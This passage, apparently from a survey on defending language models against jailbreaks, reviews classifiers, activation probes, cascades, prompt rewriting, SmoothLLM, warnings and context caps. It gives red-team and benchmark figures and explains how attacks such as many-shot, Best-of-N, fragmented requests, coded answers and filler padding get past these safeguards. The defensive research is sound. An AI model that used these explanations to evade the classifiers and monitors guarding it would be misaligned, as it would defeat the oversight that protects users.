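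Each classifier can block some attacks that the other misses. The output classifier can stop a harmful answer however the attacker obtained it, including through many-shot jailbreaking. The input classifier learned to block prompts meant to set up a code that the output classifier couldn't read.

### What the red-teamers found in 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by recruiting red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 through HackerOne, a company that runs red-teaming programs, and estimate that 183 took an active part. The red-teamers were offered up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model with no safeguards. The team estimates that the red-teamers spent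 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When answers had to be fully detailed rather than half as detailed, no report answered more than five. Many of the best reports reworded the questions to sound harmless or drew out very long answers that earned points from the automated grader. The team believes many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. No successful report used many-shot jailbreaking.

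The team also used a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts to measure how much each part of the system contributed. The model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. On these prompts, the two classifiers together cut the success rate per attempt by a factor of about 28.

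This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable commercially. The team therefore built a second system with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds, this time covering only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry. The system also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

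The second system cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. These attacks used techniques that the team had left out of the training data, and some were designed to get past classifiers. But this system, which had the low refusal rate, faced only automated tests. The red-teamers spent their 4,720 hours on the first system, which refused far too much.

The factor of 17 or more (86% divided by 5%) also doesn't directly measure how much more effort an attacker needs, because it comes from a fixed set of attacks.

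### Judging the answer in the light of the prompt

A year later, Anthropic published a redesign that addressed both the cost and some new weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers had got past the original design. In the first, they scattered fragments of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, so that the input classifier missed it. In the second, they had the model disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names for dangerous chemicals. The output classifier couldn't detect the disguise because the key to it was in the prompt.

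These attacks cause the model to make more mistakes, because it has to decode the request and encode its answer. The team tested two of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. A success rate that counts only whether the model answered would not reflect this loss. Since one attack reduced accuracy much less than the other, attackers may be able to find disguises that reduce it even less.

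The team's solution was an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the model writes. This makes a coded answer easier to detect. A fragmented request also tends to become recognizable once the model starts to reassemble it. The team could use its existing input classifier for this without additional training.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the older pair, because a larger model now had to process the answers. To reduce this, the team built a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second one that needs more. Since a flag from the first classifier only triggers another check, it can have a high false positive rate without causing many refusals. In this version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier. OpenAI uses a similar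 arrangement for GPT-5, although its first classifier only checks whether the text is about biology.

### Detectors that reuse the model's own computation

The final version replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a very small detector that reads the model's internal activations. These are the numbers that the model computes anyway as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

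P(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

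A naive probe would raise too many false alarms because one odd token can produce a high score. The team therefore trained their probe on its average score over 16 consecutive tokens. They also focused training on the parts of each text where the probe's score was highest. Otherwise, training would penalize the probe for giving low scores to the harmless opening of an answer that later became harmful.

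On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small commercial model. Combining the two worked much better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which would mainly affect researchers and students.

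In the finished system, the probe monitors every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of both scores. An attacker has to keep the probe's score low enough to avoid the second check or produce text with a low combined score.

### How much harder the new system is to break

Red-teamers attacked four versions of the system, this time with eight questions on the same kinds of weapons. The team counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

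| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of production requests refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The clearest improvement is that the final design uses less compute. If the older design added about 24% to the model's compute, as the second system of 2025 did, the final one would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the models were different.

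Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. Most of the reduction came from something other than the new architecture, and the final system refused slightly more than the two versions before it. These figures also count refusals of real attacks, so the false positive rate per request should be somewhat lower. Even at 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal, if refusals were independent.

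The 198,000 attempts on the final system took an estimated 1,736 hours. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions. Four jailbreaks had done so on the older design, after an average of 27 hours each.

The number of attempts per high-risk vulnerability rose from about 53,000 with the older design to 198,000 with the final one. But these figures are based on only 14 vulnerabilities across the two systems. If attempts on both systems had been equally likely to succeed, the final system would still have had one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time. For the last two systems, the team also gave red-teamers sample questions with grading criteria and increased the top reward to $35,000, which should have helped them find vulnerabilities. The final system is therefore probably more robust, but the size of the improvement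 is uncertain.

A bounty program also can't show what the most capable attackers could do. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers during the program, but experts outside it found one with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has also reported an automated attack on classifiers.

### Google's probes for Gemini

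Google has independently adopted a similar combination of probes and language models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini. The probes in their experiments read only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's also monitor the answer. Requests about cyberattacks are hard to classify because a defender testing a network may ask almost the same questions as someone trying to break into it.

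Long prompts were the main problem. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much. One cause is that a common type of probe averages its scores over all tokens, which dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score +5 each and all other tokens score −1 each. In a 40-token prompt the average is +2, which indicates harm. In a 10,000-token prompt it is about −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for entirely harmless text.

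Kramár and colleagues instead used the highest score, which would be +5 in both cases, or the highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens. Both changes helped with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other differences, such as conversations with several turns. Anthropic's offline comparison of probes and classifiers cut every conversation off at 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how well those probes handle much longer prompts.

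Google's cascade also differs from Anthropic's in when it uses its more expensive model. Anthropic's system does so whenever the probe's score is high. Google's accepts prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the ones in between to a language model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. The researchers also report that a cascade can outperform Gemini alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

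The researchers state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which an attacker keeps adjusting prompts until one works. The main benefit of their probes is matching the accuracy of a language-model classifier with less compute. A provider would need other measures against adaptive attacks.

### Retraining after an attack

In the red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues counted the attempts that people needed to discover a method that works on most questions. Once an attacker has found such a method, each new question may take only a few attempts, and anyone who learns the method can use it too. To measure ASR@N, researchers would instead have to attack the same requests with the classifiers on and off, and record how many had succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

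A provider can force attackers to do new work by retraining the classifier when a new method appears. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples this would take. They used six kinds of attack, including many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, and gave the defense a few successful prompts of each kind. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each attack, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a later version of Meta's classifier, on these imitations and ordinary prompts.

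With one observed example of each attack, the retrained classifier cut the average success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. For variants it had not encountered, such as many-shot prompts with more examples or conversations in a different encoding, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. The variants are the better guide to practice, since an attacker whose method stops working will probably modify it. But the researchers fixed the variants in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement would last against someone who keeps searching for new attacks.

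Peng and colleagues also tried having a language model write text patterns for a simple filter to block. This worked well against the original attacks but much less well against the variants. Generating more imitations of each example greatly improved the fine-tuned classifier, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, partly because the researchers adjusted the threshold to keep the overall refusal rate unchanged.

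The method depends on the provider discovering that a jailbreak has succeeded. Peng and colleagues assumed that a slower check, such as a human review, would identify harmful answers after the user had received them. Retraining can therefore shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working, but the first attacker still has what they learned. It protects most when a harmful project requires many answers over days or weeks, and least when a single answer is enough.

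## Rewriting prompts and adding warnings

Besides using a classifier to block prompts, a provider can change the text the model reads. Normalizing puts a prompt into a standard form, for example by correcting spelling, converting capitals to lower case, removing extra spaces or deleting speaker labels. In paraphrasing, a language model restates the request in new words. A provider can also leave the user's text unchanged and surround it with warnings to be careful.

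When a defense rewrites a prompt or adds a warning, whether the request gets answered still depends on the model. These defenses present the request in a form the model is more likely to refuse, so they do little if the model would answer the plain version anyway. Users will notice when a classifier wrongly blocks a harmless request, but they may never notice that a bad rewrite got them an answer to a slightly different question.

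### How normalizing removes random variation

Best-of-N jailbreaking works because a model can respond differently to each misspelled or oddly capitalized version of a request. Normalizing spelling and capitalization turns many of these versions into the same prompt.

Take the harmless question "what time does the library open". It has 26 letters, and each can be a capital or not, so changing capitals alone gives 2^26 versions, or about 67 million. If each of the five gaps between words can also have one space or two, there are about 2.1 billion. A program that makes every letter lower case and removes extra spaces turns all of them back into the original question. Misspellings need a further step, which doesn't catch everything:

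| What the user sends | After fixing capitals and spaces | After a dictionary spelling check |
|---|---|---|
| wHaT tImE does tHe LIBRARY open | what time does the library open | what time does the library open |
| What time does the libary open | what time does the libary open | what time does the library open |
| what tine does the library open | what tine does the library open | what tine does the library open |
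| when does the library open | when does the library open | when does the library open |

The spelling check misses the third version because "tine" is a real word, meaning a prong of a fork. The fourth contains no error to correct. Synonyms, translations, codes and extra text around the request get past normalization for the same reason. Normalizing is therefore a narrow defense. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, only two of the 34 attacks listed, including Best-of-N, rely mainly on surface edits such as reordered text and extra spaces.

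Normalizing prompts also leaves the attacker some benefit from repetition, because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. But varied prompts succeeded far more often than unaltered ones in the original Best-of-N experiments, and perfect normalizing would remove that advantage. To stop the remaining successes, the provider could record each normalized prompt that the model refuses and refuse it from then on, although this would also make any mistaken refusal permanent.

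Imperfect normalizing may not help much, because most Best-of-N successes came within the first hundred variations. If normalizing reduced 10,000 variations to 100 distinct prompts, and those prompts worked as well as randomly chosen ones, an attacker could still expect more than half as many successes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as without normalizing.

### SmoothLLM: adding noise and taking a vote

SmoothLLM, one of the first defenses designed for jailbreaks, adds random changes instead of removing them. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that the strings GCG adds to a prompt to weaken refusals are fragile. Swapping 10% of their characters for random ones cut their success rate to below 1%. The defense uses this in four steps:

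1. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a few percent of the characters in each.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It checks which responses are harmful and takes a majority vote.
4. It returns one of the responses that agree with the majority.

Suppose a harmful prompt works on a share r of the altered copies, and the results are independent. With 10 copies, the attack succeeds only if at least six draw a harmful answer, which has probability

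Σ (k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) · r^k · (1 − r)^(10 − k)

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 10. If r is 20%, the attack succeeds 0.6% of the time. If r is 80%, it succeeds 97% of the time, which is more often than without the vote. SmoothLLM therefore works well against prompts that fail when a few letters change, but it can raise the success rate of prompts that don't.

In early tests, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, and 51% of requests to Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of each prompt. It was less effective against PAIR, whose prompts are fluent English, cutting that attack's success rate by 60% across four models. Robey and colleagues also tried a crude form of normalizing, which deleted every word that wasn't in a dictionary and cut PAIR's success rate by no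 more than 32%.

A vote could also slow down Best-of-N, whose successful prompts worked again only about 30% of the time. If every such prompt had r = 30%, about 5% would pass a vote of 10, so the attacker would need roughly six times as many attempts. A prompt with r = 10% would pass only about 0.015% of the time. Because the vote reduces small chances proportionally more than large ones, it could change the slope of the attacker's success curve as well as its intercept. These figures are calculations rather than test results, and prompts that work nearly every time would still get through.

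### Paraphrasing and back-translation

Paraphrasing also exploits the fragility of GCG's strings. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 restate each prompt and gave the target model only the paraphrase. Ideally, the paraphrase keeps the request but loses the exact characters the attack depends on. They limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, which suits a short question but not a long document.

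Paraphrased instructions worked in most settings but sometimes led to worse answers, so Jain and colleagues suggested paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector had flagged. Their detector flagged text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. GCG's strings usually fit that description. The detector also flagged 6% or 9% of ordinary requests, depending on the version. The researchers considered that far too many to refuse, but paraphrasing a harmless request does less damage than refusing it.

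Unlike normalizing, paraphrasing doesn't reliably turn many versions of a request into one. Jain and colleagues ran the paraphraser at a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt could come out differently each time. The defense itself may then give an attacker who repeats a prompt some of the variation that Best-of-N needs.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) combined rewriting with SmoothLLM's approach by altering each copy of the prompt without changing its meaning. It reports that, across three models and three attacks, this method balanced stopping attacks and answering harmless requests better than earlier defenses did.

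Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe back-translation in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*. The model first answers the original prompt. A second model receives only that answer and infers a request that could have produced it, choosing the most harmful possibility if there are several. The first model then receives the inferred request as a new prompt. If it refuses, the system refuses the original request too. Otherwise the user gets the original answer.

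For example, an answer about kneading dough and heating an oven would lead to a guess like "give me a recipe for bread", however strangely the user had asked. An attacker can't write the guessed request directly, and it usually states the purpose more plainly than the original. A wrong guess could cause a needless refusal, so the system ignores the guess if the answer would be an unlikely response to it.

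### Results against an attacker who can query the defended model

These defenses looked strong mainly because researchers had tested them against fixed prompts. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, noted that as of late 2023, attacks like GCG had limited success against paraphrasing. It called for adaptive tests and for measuring how much the defenses harm ordinary performance.

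Robey and colleagues ran an adaptive version of GCG against SmoothLLM. They built an approximation of the defended system that GCG could optimize against, then tried the resulting strings on the real system. The strings worked no better than ordinary GCG strings, but this tested only one way of searching for a jailbreak.

Wang, Bai and colleagues compared two versions of PAIR on 50 harmful requests. In the fixed version, PAIR developed its prompts on the undefended model. In the adaptive version, it could query the defended system and revise its prompts in response. The table gives the share of requests for which each attack succeeded.

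| Model | Attack | No added defense | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fixed | 64% | 30% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Adaptive | 64% | 72% | 36% | 24% |
| Llama 2 13B | Fixed | 36% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | Adaptive | 36% | 18% | 46% | 6% |
| Vicuna 13B | Fixed | 92% | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| Vicuna 13B | Adaptive | 92% | 98% | 96% | 44% |

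SmoothLLM did not measurably protect GPT-3.5 or Vicuna against the adaptive attack, and paraphrasing did not measurably protect Llama 2 or Vicuna. Some defended models did slightly worse than undefended ones, but a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance with only 50 requests.

Back-translation did best, but the researchers were testing their own method, and PAIR reacted only to the system's replies. An attacker who knew how the defense worked might try to get an answer that led the second model to guess an innocent request. The 44% on Vicuna also shows how much back-translation depends on the model's training, since a model that rarely refuses may answer the guessed request too.

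Some prompts get past rewriting even though they weren't adapted to it. A fixed set of persuasive prompts succeeded on 92% of requests to GPT-3.5 with no defense, 80% with SmoothLLM and 62% with paraphrasing. A faithful paraphrase will tend to keep the persuasion because it is part of the prompt's meaning. All these models date from 2023, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems.

### Warnings around a many-shot prompt

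Warnings worked very well against many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying. Anil and colleagues added a paragraph before the user's text, warning Claude 2.0 that the coming question might be an attempt to trick it into going against its values. In the same paragraph, they told the model that it could refuse if necessary, but that the question might also be harmless. They added a shorter reminder after the user's text. The two warnings totaled less than 100 words.

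With 205 examples in the prompt, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. It also stayed low with shorter prompts, down to eight examples. It isn't clear exactly which requests the 61% and 2% figures cover, because the paper's main text gives them for requests involving deception, while its appendix describes a test on 256 questions from every category of misuse.

The researchers compared this with In-Context Defense, which puts examples of refusals before the user's text. Their examples were 20 harmful questions that Claude 2.0 had refused, and these reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Twenty refusals may have had little influence against 205 examples of compliance. More refusals might help, but the researchers considered it impractical to keep adjusting a defense to the size of the attack.

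The position of the warnings may also matter. The refusals came before the attacker's examples, whereas the second warning came last in the prompt. Anil and colleagues reported results only for the two warnings together, so their results don't show whether the second one was responsible.

The fall from 61% to 2% is hard to convert into a number of attempts. If every request had a 2% chance of success on each attempt, an attacker would need about 47 attempts to have a 61% chance again. If instead a few requests always succeeded and the rest never did, repeating them would not help. The attack was also fixed, whereas an attacker who knew the wording of the warnings could look for prompts that lead the model to disregard them.

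### Removing role markers

Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins. During training, text marked as the assistant's mostly shows good behavior, so a model may be especially likely to continue a pattern that appears under that marker. A provider can delete these markers from user input, a step called input sanitization, so that an attacker has to invent substitutes.

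Anil and colleagues found little benefit in forcing an attacker to change format. They tested Claude 2.0 with prompts that swapped the user and assistant markers, replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", or translated the examples into another language. These changes affected the intercept of the power law but not how quickly the attack improved with more examples. The altered prompts seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had not included those formats.

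In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery got more encouraging results on Llama 3.1 8B. They tested sanitization with attacks that replaced the real markers with randomly invented ones. They also fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, which included many-shot attacks followed by a proper refusal or a polite answer, as well as ordinary conversations. Half the attack examples used invented markers, so the model could learn to resist those too.

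The table gives the share of responses judged inappropriate with the longest prompts tested, which contained 28 examples for the third set of harmful questions and 48 for the other sets. A range means the two language models used as judges gave different results.

| Test set | No defense | Markers removed | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
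| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |
| Requests meant to draw insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |

Sanitization alone nearly eliminated harmful answers to the three sets of questions, but the model still insulted users more than half the time. Fine-tuning worked on all four sets. Adding sanitization to fine-tuning barely changed these percentages, although the combination usually made the harmful replies less probable than either method alone.

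The two papers disagree less about sanitization than they first seem to. Anil and colleagues tested format changes only on insults. Ackerman and Panickssery built their own insult set from the same data, and removing the markers didn't change the slope on that set either. They also suspect that sanitization helped partly because Llama 3.1 8B is a weak model that had trouble understanding invented markers. A more capable model would probably understand them and gain less protection.

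The findings on fine-tuning conflict more clearly. Unlike Anil and colleagues, Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning flattened the slope substantially, which they attribute to the invented markers in their training examples. But they only tested prompts of up to 8,192 tokens. On the first set of harmful questions, they projected that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which fits easily within many models' context windows.

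Fine-tuning did not noticeably harm the model's ability to learn from harmless examples. Ackerman and Panickssery gave it strings of ones and zeros with each digit labeled odd or even, but no instructions, so it had to work out the task from up to 64 examples. It did about as well as before. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In long ordinary conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%. None of these tests measured the effect of deleting markers from harmless prompts.

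### What rewriting costs

Deleting special tokens should rarely affect ordinary users, who have little reason to type them. Deleting labels such as "User:" or "Question:" would do more damage, because it would make interviews, plays and chat logs harder to follow.

Other kinds of normalizing can change what a prompt means. In Python, spaces at the start of a line determine which commands belong together, so removing extra spaces can break working code. If a user asks a model to proofread an essay, correcting the spelling first would remove mistakes the model is supposed to find. Lowercasing German text turns "Sie", the formal "you", into "sie", which means "she" or "they". Paraphrasing causes similar problems when a user asks about the exact wording of a contract or a poem.

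SmoothLLM's random changes to prompts reduced accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of characters changed, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Larger changes generally reduced accuracy more.

With 10 copies, SmoothLLM also takes about ten times the usual computation for every request, and the system must check the responses before it can send one. Robey and colleagues argued that this was still small compared with the roughly 256,000 queries GCG needed to find a single string. But the provider must run the defense on every request, including harmless ones, while an attacker may be able to reuse a successful string. The comparison is even less favorable with Best-of-N, because each attempt takes the attacker little effort but would require the provider to run the model ten times.

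Back-translation needs fewer runs, and the second response can stop once it is clear whether the model is refusing. But the second response can't start until the first is finished, so the user has to wait.

Warnings add almost no computation, but they may make a model needlessly cautious. Anil and colleagues did not measure how warnings affect responses to harmless requests. When they announced the research in April 2024, they wrote that they were still studying how such methods affected the usefulness of Anthropic's models. A provider could limit needless caution by adding warnings only to prompts that a classifier has flagged.

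A provider can also use the rewritten prompt only as a check. The system would first give the model a normalized copy and, if the model didn't refuse, have it answer the original. Code and quotations would then reach the model intact, but this would require an extra model call, and a mistake in the copy could still cause a needless refusal.

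## Context-length limits and the screening of long prompts

Many-shot jailbreaking requires a long prompt, so a provider can weaken it by capping the number of tokens in a request well below what the model can handle. A cap takes almost no computation to enforce, and an attacker can't get around it by rewording the prompt. But it also blocks users who need to submit documents longer than the cap.

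### How many attempts a cap adds

The power law for many-shot attacks describes the average log-probability of particular harmful replies, which doesn't convert directly into the chance of getting any harmful reply. Anil and colleagues also measured that chance on Claude 2.0 for four categories of request, and the table gives their results. The figures in brackets are the average number of attempts an attacker would need, which is 1/p if every request in a category has the same chance p.

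| Category | 8 shots | 64 shots | 205 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.4% (256) | 13.7% (7.3) | 39.1% (2.6) |
| Deception | 1.2% (85) | 36.7% (2.7) | 72.7% (1.4) |
| Discrimination | 0.8% (128) | 33.2% (3.0) | 67.6% (1.5) |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0% (unknown) | 31.3% (3.2) | 57.4% (1.7) |

A cap at 64 shots would barely slow an attacker down, because three or four attempts at that length give at least the same chance of success as one attempt with 205 shots. With a cap at 8 shots, reaching that chance takes roughly 110 to 145 attempts in the three categories where the short prompts worked at all. Together, those attempts contain only four to six times as much text as the single 205-shot prompt, so the attacker's extra effort would mostly be in sending more requests.

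The 8-shot figures are very uncertain. All the percentages are multiples of 1/256, so 0.4% probably represents one harmful answer. The automated grader agreed with human labels about 98% of the time, so its errors alone could account for every success at 8 shots. But an attacker can make a short prompt more effective by combining methods. When Anil and colleagues added a known jailbreak phrase to each example, the success rate rose at every length they tried.

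A cap that ruled out many-shot examples would also slow down Best-of-N, which Hughes and colleagues had made much faster by adding them.

The cap would have to be very low to have this effect. The longest prompts in Anil and colleagues' test were nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 per example. At that rate, 64 shots take about 22,000 tokens. Eight shots take about 2,700, which is less than a typical context window at the start of 2023. Shorter examples would fit more shots under the same cap. The attack prompts in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* averaged about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, including the text its defense added.

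### Long prompts without harmful examples

The length of a many-shot prompt may matter more than the content of its examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled the context windows of open-weight Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of different kinds of text. They then asked 50 harmful questions, chosen because models had refused them without the extra text.

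To separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples, one study used sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 examples that each filled 128,000 tokens. The attacks' success rate depended mainly on length. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and on the Llama models they worked better. Repeating one example, or filling the space with ordinary prose or lorem ipsum, also weakened refusals.

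Safety training may have contributed to this vulnerability to harmless examples. Before instruction tuning, harmful examples made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to give harmful answers, but harmless examples did not. The tuned version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Kim and colleagues therefore doubt that training on harmful examples alone can solve the problem.

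However, the prompts in these comparisons also contained a role-play instruction designed to weaken refusals. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached the maximum length. The filler therefore seems to have mainly strengthened the role-play jailbreak rather than worked as a jailbreak by itself. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* makes the stronger claim that harmless context alone is a primary cause of weaker safety. It also reports a case where longer prompts reduced refusals without increasing harmful answers, perhaps because the model was less able to do the task.

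With question-and-answer examples, Kim and colleagues' success rates typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. A simple power law would predict a steady rise instead. A cap somewhat below the full context window might prevent the late rise while leaving users most of the space, but no practical cap would remove the early peak. This is only a guess for commercial models, since the main experiments used open-weight models from 2024.

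These findings are a problem for any filter that looks only for harmful examples, because a prompt padded with placeholder Latin contains none. To catch such a prompt, the filter has to find the request itself, which may be a few dozen tokens out of 100,000. This is much harder than recognizing hundreds of harmful answers in a row.

It isn't clear how these findings extend to prompts of a million tokens. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Even models with context windows of more than a million tokens got much worse at their tasks by about 100,000 tokens. Refusal rates shifted unpredictably, and for some models they rose. A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a safer agent, because it can include refusals made after the agent has begun a harmful task. Results at 128,000 tokens are therefore a poor basis for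 predicting how dangerous much longer prompts are.

### What a cap takes from users

The next table shows how much of a context window would remain under caps of 2,700 and 22,000 tokens, the approximate lengths of 8 and 64 shots. The models date from 2024 and 2025. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* lists the first three windows, and *When Refusals Fail* reports the fourth as the developer's claim.

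| Model | Context window (tokens) | Left by a 2,700-token cap | Left by a 22,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 2% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200,000 | 1.4% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 million | 0.3% | 2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | 0.1% | 1% |

In English, 22,000 tokens is around 16,000 words, which is enough for a long article but not for a novel, a large set of contracts or most codebases. Users could split a document into parts, but the model might then miss a contradiction between page 10 and page 300.

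A cap on context length would affect agents even when the user has typed only one sentence. An agent fixing a bug adds every file it opens and every error message it receives to its context. The software can summarize earlier steps to save space, but the summary may leave out a detail that the agent needs later.

A cap on context length would also limit users who teach a model a task by giving it many harmless examples. Anil and colleagues considered a cap undesirable because it makes the model less useful.

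### Caps for some users and limits on dialogue turns

A provider could reduce these drawbacks by capping context length only for some accounts or tasks. For example, it could give new accounts a short window and established business customers the full one. This would stop casual attackers, but anyone who obtained a business account could run the full-length attack. A many-shot jailbreak may also need only one prompt, so the provider may have little earlier misuse to help it decide which accounts to restrict.

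Length caps that vary by task have a different weakness, which is that the provider has to work out the task from text that the user controls. If a provider allows long prompts for code review but only short ones for general questions, a user can put any amount of ordinary prose in the comments of a code file.

A provider could also limit the dialogue turns that users can supply through its API, as chat applications already did in 2024. It could store its model's replies and reject any assistant turn that doesn't match one. This would inconvenience developers who write example turns to show the model what they want, or who move a conversation from another company's model.

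An attacker could still get around a limit on turns by writing the whole dialogue as plain text inside one message. Anil and colleagues examined why this works by replacing the labels "user" and "assistant" with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the model's internal representations of the new labels came to resemble those of the real ones. A limit on turns also would not block filler written as continuous prose.

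### Why classifiers miss harm in long prompts

Instead of restricting length, a provider can run a classifier on the whole prompt. Users can then still submit long documents, but the classifier may be unable to process them in full. Llama Guard 2, the classifier that Peng and colleagues retrained on new attacks, has a context window of 8,192 tokens. Their system cut the middle out of longer prompts, so it would have discarded nearly nine-tenths of a 70,000-token prompt. The classifier might still recognize a many-shot attack from the examples at either end, but it would miss a single harmful passage in the middle.

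A classifier can miss harmful text in a long prompt even when the whole prompt fits in its context window. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful samples in Wikipedia text and tested 15 open classifiers, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of harmful samples that the classifiers caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Llama Guard 3 fell from 66% to 15%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, the most robust, fell from 84% to 69%.

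The main cause was dilution. Detection fell from 76% to 25% when Chen and colleagues filled the space with Wikipedia text, but only from 85% to 68% when they filled it with copies of the harmful sample. Their proposed explanation is based on attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a language model gives each part of a text. The weights add up to one, so more filler leaves less for everything else. In the six classifiers they examined, the weight on the harmful sample fell by a factor of three to five, and the score for "unsafe" fell relative to the score for "safe".

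Long prompts can also stop a classifier from giving a usable verdict. Many classifiers are themselves language models, so the examples in a many-shot prompt can influence them too. The classifier YuFeng-XGuard caught only 11% of many-shot attacks, mainly because 88% of its outputs did not follow the required format. Another classifier, WildGuard, produced malformed outputs 40% of the time at 32,000 words. A provider could treat every malformed verdict as a flag, but this would block some harmless users.

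### Screening in segments

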